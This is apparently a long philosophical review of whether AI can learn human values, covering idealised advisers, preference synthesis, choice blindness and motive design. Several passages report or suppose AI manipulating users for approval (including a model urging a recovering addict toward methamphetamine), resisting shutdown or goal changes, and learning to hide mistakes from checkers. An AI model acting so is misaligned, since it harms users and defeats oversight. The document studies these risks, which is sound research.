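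A defender of Brandt could require the person to consider every presentation of the facts, but the order in which she meets them and the attention she gives each might also affect what she ends up wanting. The defence works better when different presentations lead to the same desire. If Ana wants to visit her friend whether she reads about the illness in a message or sees her friend's face on a screen, the assistant doesn't need to decide which presentation is ideal.

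### Comparing lives that nobody can live together

Full information about how to live would include what each possible life is like. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no single person could have all this information. Some experiences can't be understood from description alone, so the ideal adviser would have to live each life. If she lived them one after another, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones. Sobel gave the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. Someone who has already spent forty years in a city can't experience Amish life without that knowledge. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but at the end she would have to remember them all at once to compare them, and it is unclear whether one person could do so fairly.

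Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever path people take, they come to value some of what it contains. To compare these paths, the adviser needs some character of her own, and Rosati argues that any character would make her more responsive to some lives than to others.

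Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in 2013 that a parliament might work where a single adviser can't. Each member would know one life, or a few, from the inside, and the members would negotiate, so no single mind would need to know every life. But the designer would have to choose the voting rules, and the parliament may recommend a different life under different rules.

Even a perfect adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. Sobel pointed out that a vastly more capable self might see Ana's life the way people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ana would be better off dead. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati held that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. An adviser transformed by information may no longer care about the same things.

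Rosati also thought that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although those motives may conflict with her ideal of the kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are already among her motives, so the adviser can take them into account. This reply helps if Ana's ideal of loyalty is clear to her, but it doesn't help with the adviser who thinks she should die.

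Another response is to limit what the adviser may recommend. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that what a person's informed self can reasonably want her actual self to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to her. The adviser could rely on telling Ana that her friend has a fever, but not on a theory she would find incomprehensible, even if it were true. A drawback of this limit is that a person could never benefit from a truth she cannot understand.

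### Which idealisation?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most thorough criticism from within AI safety in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had leaned towards the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it, but came to doubt that any one idealisation has special authority.

He contrasts people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, which has "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program. A designer could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to see whether its goal was still there. People have no such slot, so if a person's values are whatever the idealisation produces, the designer can't check the output against them to see whether the process has clarified or replaced them.

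Suppose a novel turns altruists into egoists without making any false statements or logical errors. An altruist who learns what it would do to her has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. She now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it an insight. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't explain. This self tells him that it is a little like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the other self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

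Carlsmith looks for something that could determine the right process of reflection and finds a problem with each candidate. The facts don't seem to be enough, because they can't settle how much weight to give simple principles against strong intuitions, or why a calm hour is a better time to judge than an angry one. The person's present opinions about how to reflect might determine the process, but she may be torn about that too, and if her opinions settle the matter, they can never be wrong. Appealing to the opinions she would have once idealised is circular. It is also too easy a test to pass, because a person brainwashed into maximising paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

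There is also no obvious point at which to stop reflecting. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years and another ten checked each step, he would still wonder why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years instead.

He offers two replies on behalf of the view he criticises. The first is that nearly all reasonable processes may lead to the same result. The second is that the results may differ without it mattering much, just as we can call a man bald without knowing exactly how few hairs make him so. Almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that these would be mistakes. Paul Christiano commented on the essay that asking what an idealised self would judge good is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't work as a definition. He preferred small steps, in which each slightly wiser self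 approves the next, but admitted that even the simple steps involve value judgements.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can at most be advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, and Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. That may be good advice for a person, but a designer can't use it to specify a target. The designer has to build in a normative assumption about which advisers count, unless the machine leaves the choice to the person each time.

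### Does reflection bring people together?

Nobody can run the full experiment that would test Carlsmith's first reply, but there is evidence about more ordinary reflection. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published a study of how professional philosophers judge cases in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. The order of the cases changed the philosophers' answers as much as it changed those of other academics. The effect was no smaller among experts on these issues, or among participants who were required to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This is a small-scale version of the dependence on order that worried Carlsmith.

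Philosophers haven't reached agreement after long careers of reflection either. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, they divided fairly evenly between theories of ethics based on consequences, on duties and on virtues. But they may agree more about particular cases than about theories, and Yudkowsky had in mind much longer reflection than a few decades.

Discussion between opponents has had more encouraging results. In September 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss policy using balanced briefing materials. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Opinions about policy depend partly on facts, so the change doesn't show that people's basic values had converged.

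Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked more directly about moral views in a 2022 survey of about 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who thought early abortion acceptable said they would not change their minds even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of respondents thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change a moral belief in the next ten years.

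The respondents were more flexible about procedures. The researchers described seven ways of settling policy, including democracy, debate between well-meaning experts and thinking for a long time. They then asked people to imagine a future society in which everyone was cleverer than the cleverest people today, well educated and well intentioned. Even if the result was the opposite of their own view on abortion, people on average approved of every procedure except leaving the decision to friends and family.

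Hobbhahn and Landgrebe took this as mild evidence that people would support an AI that follows a process of reflection rather than anyone's current moral beliefs. But people in surveys tend to agree with whatever the researcher puts to them, and these respondents mostly expected each process to lead towards their own opinions. The sample was not representative, and none of the questions mentioned AI. The survey also measured people's predictions about themselves, and someone who has never spent a year reflecting on abortion may not know how that would affect their view.

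### Combining the preferences a person has now

Stuart Armstrong set out an alternative in a 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences. Yudkowsky would predict the end of a long process, whereas Armstrong would start from the judgements a person already makes. For example, Ana imagines her friend alone and then with company, and judges that company is better. Armstrong called a small comparison like this a partial preference. An AI would collect many of them, give each a weight and combine them into one utility function. Armstrong also allows brief hypothetical questions, such as what Ana would want if she learned that her friend had a fever.

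Some preferences in the collection are about other preferences and can change their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's craving for cake on the sofa has a weight of 4 and her wish to visit her friend has a weight of 3. She also wants her cravings to count for less. If the AI takes this to mean half as much, the craving falls to 2 and the visit outweighs it. If the AI cuts the craving by only a fifth, it falls to 3.2 and still outweighs the visit, because the cut has to be more than a quarter to change the result.

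The data doesn't determine the size of the cut. Ana has said "less", but she may never have thought about how much less. The assistant could ask her, but her answer at six o'clock, with the cake in front of her, may differ from her answer the next morning. The original weights have the same problem, because a designer has to decide whether a strong feeling that lasts ten minutes outweighs a mild one that lasts for years.

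Armstrong accepted that his method would need many such choices. He aimed for an adequate result that avoids disaster, and didn't claim there was one correct answer. His method stays close to present judgements, so it avoids the galaxy-sized adviser and much of the risk that a long chain of reasonable steps will end somewhere terrible. But it also preserves more of people's present mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to discover which of today's ordinary practices will look to our descendants the way slavery looks to us, and a synthesis of present preferences could easily miss them. Dearnaley's evolutionary account, which treats some preferences as poorly suited to modern conditions, would correct a different set of errors.

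### Preferences that the AI itself changes

All these proposals assume that the AI can study what a person wants without changing it, but a system that talks to someone every day will inevitably have some influence on what they want. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in 2004. An AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes would become one of the main forces shaping what people later want, and he was still looking for a way to stop this from becoming an endless loop.

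Micah Carroll and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function, but in their model it depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. The designer then has to choose between the person's earlier and later reward functions.

Suppose Ana rates an evening with her friend at 6 and an evening of videos at 4. The assistant could spend a month showing her videos that fit her moods increasingly well, after which she would rate videos at 9 and her friend at 2. Switching from her friend to videos would then improve her evenings from 6 to 9 by her new ratings, but worsen them from 6 to 4 by her original ones. An AI that maximises her satisfaction at each moment therefore has a reason to change her preferences, even if nobody designed it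 to manipulate anyone.

Relying on Ana's original ratings would prevent this, but if she later came to love the piano, the assistant would keep steering her back to her earlier preferences. The AI could instead use the preferences she would have developed without it. That requires predicting a life that never happened, in which she might have picked up prejudices or an addiction. Carroll and colleagues also considered a rule that allows the AI to act only if every version of the person, before and after, prefers the result to being left alone. This rules out the month of videos, but it could also rule out helping a smoker quit if she is currently happy to smoke. They compared eight definitions of what the AI should aim for, and found that each either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use.

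A later paper by Marcus Williams, Carroll and others, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards a chatbot for approval. Some of the simulated users would rate harmful encouragement highly, and the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, a model could learn to recognise them and behave well towards everyone else. In one conversation, a model urged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week.

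Real people may be easier or harder to manipulate than the simulated ones. In either case, an average rating would hide the damage, because 98 out of 100 users received good answers. If a designer tried to remove the incentive by forbidding the assistant to change what Ana wants, the assistant also couldn't tell her that her friend has a fever, because that news would change what she wants.

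## Whether there are human values to be found

Every proposal so far assumes that Ana has values, or would have them after reflection, and that evidence about her can lead an assistant to them. Alexey Turchin, whose survey with Denkenberger compared researchers' theories of value, attacked this assumption in 2019. He held that human values are useful descriptions of behaviour and not real objects. He raised dozens of objections, but the core of his argument runs roughly as follows:

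1. An AI can learn a person's values only if a stable and finite body of facts about her predicts her choices.
2. Those facts must be separable from the rest of her mind, because otherwise the AI would need a copy of her whole brain.
3. People's choices depend so much on situation, mood and chance that their values predict them poorly.
4. What a person says, thinks, feels and does can each suggest different values, and so can data from her brain.
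5. The brain doesn't store values separately from memories, beliefs and habits.
6. A person's values are therefore descriptions that an observer makes, and observers can describe the same person in different ways.
7. Anyone who picks out one description as the true one is making a judgement about what matters, which the facts about the person do not supply.

Turchin concluded that AI safety researchers should replace the idea of human values or use it very cautiously. He compared values to a mountain with several summits, which a geographer could count as one, two or three mountains. By contrast, a utility function that a programmer has written into a machine exists regardless of how anyone describes the machine.

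The last premise resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour fits any reward function. But their result leaves open that Ana has a true reward function which her behaviour doesn't reveal, whereas Turchin doubted that she has one at all.

### Seminarians in a hurry

Turchin took much of his evidence that values predict behaviour poorly from *The Person and the Situation*, a book by the social psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett. Its best-known example is an experiment on 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973). Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Before they left, an assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in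 a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those who went straight over and 10% of those who were late. The students had also filled in questionnaires about whether they treated religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself or as a search for meaning, but their answers did not predict who would help.

Turchin quoted the 63% and the 10%. The gap is large, but the groups were small. The percentages work out to 5 of 8 students and 1 of 10. If two more of the late students had stopped, the 10% would have been 30%.

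About half the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger whom two religious officials have passed by. Darley and Batson found no significant effect of the topic and concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, an exasperated critique on an internet forum, points out that 10 of the 19 students with the parable helped, compared with 6 of the 21 with the other topic. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect. The critique goes on to claim that the parable did make students more helpful, but the numbers are too small to establish that either. (The psychologist Anthony Greenwald had also disputed the conclusion in 1975.)

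Even if hurry reliably made the students less likely to help, that would not show that their values had no effect on what they did. The questionnaires measured kinds of religiosity, not how much a student cared about strangers. When Darley and Batson interviewed the students afterwards, some of those who had hurried past said they had not realised at the time that the man might need help. Others had seemed anxious when they arrived. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they had a reason to stop and a reason to go on. Darley and Batson attributed their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". A learner who knew only that these students valued kindness would have predicted their behaviour badly, but could have done better by also finding out what they had noticed and whom they had promised to help.

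Turchin also cites Ross and Nisbett, who say that predictions of what someone will do in a new situation, whether based on her traits or her past behaviour, have a correlation of at most about 0.3 with what she does. Such predictions therefore account for at most about 9% of the variation in behaviour (0.3 squared).

By the same measure, situations do not predict a single act very well either. In the seminary experiment, the correlation between hurry and helping was 0.37 in size, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in helping. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted several famous effects of situations into correlations and found that they were all around 0.4.

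The ceiling also applies only to single acts. Suppose Ana's behaviour on any one evening has a correlation of 0.3 with how loyal she generally is, and everything else that affects it varies independently from one evening to the next. The correlation between her loyalty and her average behaviour over *n* evenings is then

√(0.09*n* / (1 + 0.09(*n* − 1)))

This gives 0.3 for one evening and 0.84 for 25 evenings. Real evenings are not independent, but the psychologist Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many days.

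So Ana's values are poor predictors of what she will do tonight, but they are probably better predictors of how she tends to live. Turchin had a good reason to care about single choices, though. He accepted that a model of someone's preferences might predict 80% of her choices, which is enough for a company deciding how many red T-shirts to make. But he worried about unusual, irreversible decisions, such as whether to upload human minds to computers, because there is no record of similar choices to average.

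Turchin also cited the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Critics have since attacked the experiment heavily. In 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported from its archives that the organisers had coached the guards to be harsh. If so, the experiment is poor evidence that a role alone can override people's values.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

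There is better evidence that what people say can differ from what they choose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in a few rounds he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting people who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. Most of those who didn't notice explained a choice they had never made. One man mentioned that he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

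The researchers called this choice blindness, and in 2012 they found it in moral opinions too. They gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed two of the statements they had just rated, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked. In a later study of political opinions, people who had accepted false answers still leaned towards them a week later.

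This is a serious problem for an assistant that learns by asking. If it wrongly recorded that Ana had chosen to stay at home and then asked her why, she might give several good reasons and come to believe them. Her explanation would look like independent confirmation of the record.

However, choice blindness doesn't show that people have no preferences. The participants did pick a face, and some of them noticed the switch. Most of the choices also mattered little to them, whereas few parents would accept the wrong child from a nursery. The experiments support Turchin's claim that different kinds of evidence can disagree, and they suggest that disagreement is most likely when a person cares least about the choice.

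### The rational agent inside

Economists have had a similar dispute, because people's choices often depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and a sum of money gave the mug a median value of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back gave it a median value of $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

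Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. This is usually called preference purification. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they inferred what a diner would want without hyperbolic discounting. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have explained many of the supposed faults, but they have not found evidence of such an agent.

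Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and picks whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and he may be unable to work out how from facts and logic alone. If so, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a mistake in reasoning. He could decide to always take the fruit for the sake of consistency, but he would be inventing that preference rather than discovering one Joe already had.

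Some choices still count as mistakes under this argument. If two companies sell identical electricity and a customer chooses the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, she has clearly made a mistake, since nearly everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing. Mistakes are harder to identify when a choice involves several things a person cares about and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

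Hausman (2016), a philosopher of economics who had himself recommended purifying preferences, answered the critique in *On the Econ within*. He questioned the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. According to his opponents, he argued that we don't need to imagine an inner agent to say that Joe would rather eat fruit. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets. Joe can also confirm or dispute this himself.

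*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to him, adds detail to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the counter without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on his mood.

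Hausman's evidence is good when it is all consistent, as it would be if Joe regretted the cake at work, at parties and while he was still eating it. Infante and colleagues show that it may be inconsistent, but their Joe is invented, and how many people resemble him is an empirical question. Their critique is strongest against economists who assume without checking that a consistent preference exists in every case.

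In *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), the philosopher Lukas Beck tries to defend purification without the inner agent by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist could then ask what would make Joe's preferences coherent without supposing that a hidden reasoner has already worked it out. This removes the odd psychological assumption, but there may be several ways to make a set of preferences coherent. A student would be equally consistent pricing the mug at $3.12, $5 or $7.12, as long as the price was the same in both conditions.

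Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a health survey were inconsistent. The doctor can tidy the answers into a usable ranking, much as an economist studying unemployment assigns each worker one home address even though some have two and some have none. She need not claim that the patient had this ranking in mind all along. Ana's assistant could treat its model of her the same way.

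### A mind of many parts

A 2018 essay by Jan Kulveit supports Turchin's claim that values aren't separate from the rest of the mind. It combines two ideas. The first is predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts partly to make those predictions come true. On this theory, hunger involves something like a standing prediction of being well fed, which a person fulfils by eating. The same brain state then serves as both a belief and a desire, so nobody could remove the beliefs and keep the desires. The second idea is that the mind consists of many interacting parts, each with something like its own aims, and that behaviour results from how they compete and compromise.

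If Ana's mind works like this, a designer has to decide which part or process the assistant should align with. Kulveit described four options. The assistant could go by the result of the competition, such as what she approves of, without questioning her further, but this would ignore the parts of her that lost. It could also ask her questions, but a cleverly worded question can favor one part of her over the others. She might answer differently a minute apart if asked "Do you deserve a rest?" and then "Is your friend alone?" A more ambitious option is to align with the whole system, including how Ana's mind settles its conflicts, perhaps by training a large neural network on a lot of data about people. The last option is to define the aim less directly, so that the assistant simply tries to do what Ana wants it to do. That is a sensible instruction, but it doesn't specify which part of her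 the assistant should follow.

Turchin also argued against separating values because they restrain one another. A fox that gets into a henhouse kills every chicken, because foxes evolved without a mechanism to stop them. People's appetites have limits, but many come from outside the appetite itself. Ana stops eating cake because she is full, or because she remembers what the dentist told her. An AI that extracted her liking for cake and maximised it would serve a motive that has never operated in her on its own.

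This is a strong objection to an AI that collects values one by one and maximises each, but it doesn't show that the parts of motivation can't be studied. Berridge's rats lost their wanting and kept their liking, so at least some components can be separated. An account of a person can also be useful without sharp boundaries, just as meteorologists can predict where a storm is going even though it has no exact edge.

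### Patterns that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent decades asking whether beliefs and desires are real or only a way of talking. He imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth by calculating the motion of each particle. One Martian watches a human listen to a woman's side of a phone call. She learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian needs a vast calculation to reach the same prediction, and the human's success looks like magic to it. Dennett thought that Martians who described only particles would miss something real.

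According to Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described using less information than it takes to list every item. A record of whether Ana ate cake or soup on each of 100 evenings has 100 entries. If she eats cake after work and soup at weekends, with six exceptions, one sentence and six dates will reproduce the whole record. The pattern is a fact about Ana, even though no neuron in her brain contains the sentence.

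On Dennett's view, Turchin's conclusion doesn't follow from his sixth premise, because a description can depend on an observer's interests and still be right or wrong. The observer who says that Ana eats soup after work is mistaken. But Dennett also agreed with Turchin about the mountain. He accepted that two observers might describe the same person's beliefs and desires differently, each allowing for different exceptions, and predict her behavior about equally well. He thought that no deeper fact would then show which observer was right.

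Knowing which patterns predict a person's behavior is also not enough to choose a target for an AI. Ana's habit of reaching for her phone is very reliable, perhaps more so than her loyalty. Dennett's account implies that both patterns are real, but it doesn't settle which one the assistant should serve.

John Wentworth and David Lorell defended the reality of values in 2024 by pointing out that people can be mistaken about their own. Someone may train for years as a lawyer because she is sure she wants to be one, and then discover that she doesn't. Her experience makes sense if there was something about her to discover. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that the brain treats reward as evidence about its own values, much as it treats light as evidence about objects. This explains why people discount some rewards. If Ana enjoyed a dull meeting and then learned that someone had drugged her coffee,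 she would attribute her enjoyment to the drug and not conclude that she values meetings.

They compared values to Harry Potter. Harry doesn't exist in the physical world, but a reader can be wrong about the colour of his eyes, and someone who has read one book can learn more about him from the next. Similarly, a person's values may exist only in the model her brain uses to make sense of its rewards, and she can still be mistaken about them.

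The comparison explains how people can be wrong about something that isn't a physical object, and it also partly supports Turchin. The books settle Harry's eye colour, but if they never mention his blood type, there is nothing for a reader to find out. Likewise, Ana's values might include wanting her friend to recover but not determine how much rest she would give up to help. Choice blindness complicates this further, because a person who believes she is discovering what she values may sometimes be making it up.

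### Working with several imperfect models

Charlie Steiner, another AI alignment researcher, accepted that people have no single set of true values and asked how an AI could still learn from them. His series of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*, is about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. AI researchers usually describe the danger as an AI maximising a measure *U* that differs from a person's true values *V*. Steiner thought there was no *V*, because inferring a person's values requires someone to decide what counts as part of the person and what to do when she says different things at different times.

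Without *V*, it becomes hard to say what an AI has done wrong when it maximises the wrong thing. Steiner's answer was to compare imperfect models of a person with one another instead of with the truth. Suppose the assistant has three models of Ana, and that they score three plans as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Model of her choices | Model of what she says | Model of how she feels later |
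|---|---|---|---|
| Send groceries tonight, visit tomorrow | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Leave her on the sofa with her phone | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Alter her brain so that she enjoys only videos | 50 | −20 | 40 |

An assistant that maximised the average score would alter Ana's brain, because that plan averages about 23 and the groceries average under 7. But the very high scores behind that average come from models trained on Ana's ordinary evenings, and nobody has any evidence that those models apply to a person with a different brain. The wide disagreement between the columns is a sign that they may not. On Steiner's approach, the assistant should prefer plans in the range where its models have worked and roughly agree, so it would send the groceries.

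This removes the need for Turchin's first premise. An AI can learn a lot about Ana without a complete and stable set of facts that predicts all her choices, just as engineers build bridges using models they know would fail at extreme temperatures. One of Turchin's readers made a similar point, that almost everyone, at almost any moment, would rather not be injured or lose someone they love. An AI that knew only this would be safer than one that didn't. Turchin replied that it would be hard to write a full and safe list of such preferences. He was probably right, but a partial list can still rule out many disasters.

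Steiner's approach still requires the judgement in Turchin's last premise, because a designer has to choose which models to include and how much disagreement to tolerate. Agreement can also be misleading. Three models of a slaveholder, based on his choices, his words and his feelings, might all have approved of returning people who escaped. And avoiding strange plans doesn't help the assistant when the models disagree about something ordinary, such as whether Ana should rest or go out.

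Turchin's argument therefore doesn't establish that there is nothing to learn. A learner can be useful without the stable and separable set of values that some of his premises require, and situations influence people less than he supposed. He was right that the evidence can conflict, that more than one description may fit it, and that someone has to judge which description an AI should act on.

Turchin's own alternatives need the same judgement. He suggested that an AI might attend to people's wants instead of their values, since wants are simpler. He could tell from his cat's meows whether she wanted food, an open door or a cuddle, but working out her values would have taken many more assumptions. But at this moment Ana wants cake and her phone. Turchin also recommended more work on complete models of the human brain, which would avoid having to summarise a person. A perfect copy of Joe's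 brain would choose the cake at the counter and regret it in front of the mirror, so the designer would still have to decide when to ask it.

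## Having a human motive and caring about a person who has it

Suppose the assistant's designer has decided that it should take Ana's hunger into account. The designer still has to choose how, because "I want to eat" can be built into a machine in different ways. A literal copy would make the assistant want food for itself. Replacing "I" with "Ana" would make it want Ana to eat. Concern for Ana would give it a reason to consider her hunger along with her health, her plans and whatever else matters to her. If Ana has to fast tonight for a blood test in the morning, an assistant that only wants her to eat will order dinner anyway, while one that cares about her will remind her of the test.

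### Desires that refer to their owner

Turchin pointed out that most human desires refer to the person who has them. A hungry man wants to eat the food himself. The "I" in his desire refers to whoever has it, so copying the desire into another mind changes what it is about. Turchin concluded that an AI should aim at the same state of the world as the person without having the same preference. It shouldn't want sex with humans, for example, but it could want to help its owner have children.

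The change matters more for some motives than for others:

| Ana's motive | Copied literally | Redirected to Ana | Concern for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | The AI resists being switched off | It keeps her alive at any cost | It protects her but lets her go climbing |
| Status | It wants people to admire it | It wants people to admire her | It asks whether a promotion would make her happier |
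| Revenge | It wants to hurt whoever wronged it | It wants to hurt whoever wronged her | It takes her anger seriously and helps her complain |

Redirecting a motive makes hunger harmless, but not revenge. A capable assistant that wanted Ana's enemies to suffer could do far more damage than Ana could. Caring only about Ana isn't enough either, because ruining a rival might be good for her. The assistant would also have to care about the rival or follow a norm against harming people.

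Some desires are about what someone else wants. Turchin's example is "I want M. to love me". If Ana has this desire, an assistant that wanted M. to love her might manipulate M. It would also have to work out whether Ana wants loving behaviour, declarations of love or the feeling itself.

Turchin worried that an AI would find a preference about someone else's wellbeing a burden and look for ways to get rid of it. People's concern for others doesn't usually work like this. Steven Byrnes imagines a man who is years into a campaign to prevent nuclear war when someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. His goal is outside himself, and he protects it as firmly as he would his own interests.

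### An AI that claims nothing for itself

Most people support everyone's right not to be killed and feel especially strongly about their own. Dearnaley argues that an aligned AI would support this right for all humans without claiming it for itself, since it is neither human nor alive. He expects a language model that imitates people to claim the right for itself, so its developers would have to train it not to.

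Dearnaley's reasons come from evolutionary psychology. Human moral instincts evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have interests of their own and can become allies. People build AI systems, as beavers build dams, and can train them to want to help. He thinks people naturally make the mistake of treating such a system as an ally with its own claims. He also thinks an alliance with a superintelligence would go badly, probably leaving humans as something like domesticated animals at best. He therefore calls it a category error to give an AI moral weight.

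A reader objected that science may be unable to settle questions about conscious experience, because experience is subjective. If an AI could suffer, its suffering might matter even if nobody had to bargain with it. Dearnaley's argument at most supports building an AI that makes no claims for itself. Whether people would owe that AI anything is a separate question, as it would be for a person brought up never to complain. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions, but even he compares their role to that of a servant kept in service by its own motives instead of by chains and cages. He sets aside the ethics of this.

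The same reader thought that copying human values would be unsafe in any case, because they include ambition and a taste for dominance. Beren Millidge similarly thinks that most dangerous human traits come from innate drives, such as the drives for status, power and survival, and he would leave these out of AI systems wherever possible. In his account, people learn many of their other values as concepts from their culture, and an AI could learn those without the drives.

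Building an AI without a survival drive wouldn't remove every reason for it to survive. An assistant that wants to get groceries to Ana's friend can't deliver them if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. Byrnes considers this kind of reasoning a strong default but not an inevitable one, since an AI may have other desires that outweigh it. An AI might resist changes to its goals for similar reasons, but people often welcome changes in their own desires as they get older.

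Researchers also disagree about where the desire for status comes from. In a discussion with Byrnes, one participant argued that the brain has a general drive to control what happens. Once a child understands that other people affect what happens, the same drive leads her to seek influence over them, and status is a measure of that influence. Byrnes thinks status-seeking comes at least partly from specific social instincts. If he is right, designers could leave those instincts out of an AI. If the other participant is right, an AI with a general drive for control might seek power over people even without a drive for status.

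### The case for social instincts

Byrnes thinks designers could also leave out too much of human motivation. He traces human compassion to innate social rewards, and expects an AI without anything comparable to be indifferent to people. He considers indifference the default, like his own indifference to whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves, and thinks compassion needs explaining.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) is about a hypothetical future AI that, like a brain, keeps learning from rewards. To show what is unusual about compassion, he imagines an all-powerful being called Omega that hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes presses a button that puts a speck of dust in an alien's eye, and he presses it. The offers get worse every day. By the tenth, pressing the button would destroy a planet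 of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would find out and he could never meet the aliens.

An AI in training might respond differently to a series of temptations. Suppose it starts with a strong aversion to hiding its mistakes, stored as a value *V* of −10, and gets a reward of 2 each time it hides one successfully. If it corrects half of its prediction error each time, *V* rises from −10 to −4, then −1, then +0.5. After getting away with it three times, the AI finds hiding mistakes attractive.

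Byrnes doesn't learn the same lesson from Omega because thinking about suffering aliens is unpleasant for him, and that unpleasantness is as real as stubbing his toe. This reward depends on what he is thinking, whereas the AI's reward depends only on what the people checking its work can see. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise people from faces, voices and touch, and updates what it has learned only when someone is present. The learned response still works at other times, so the thought of her friend alone in bed can upset Ana even though her friend is across town and will never know how Ana spent the evening. Byrnes calls this account simplified, and the mechanism is a hypothesis.

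A designer could imitate the arrangement by stopping some of an AI's desires from updating in certain situations. If the AI in the example stopped updating whenever nobody could check its work, *V* would stay at −10. But the AI would also be unable to correct any mistaken aversions in those situations.

Byrnes uses "sculpting" to mean the way rewards change an AI's desires. With too much sculpting, the desires fit the reward signal so closely that the AI exploits the signal's faults. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. With too little sculpting, the AI may keep whatever desires it acquired early on, which could depend on accidents of training.

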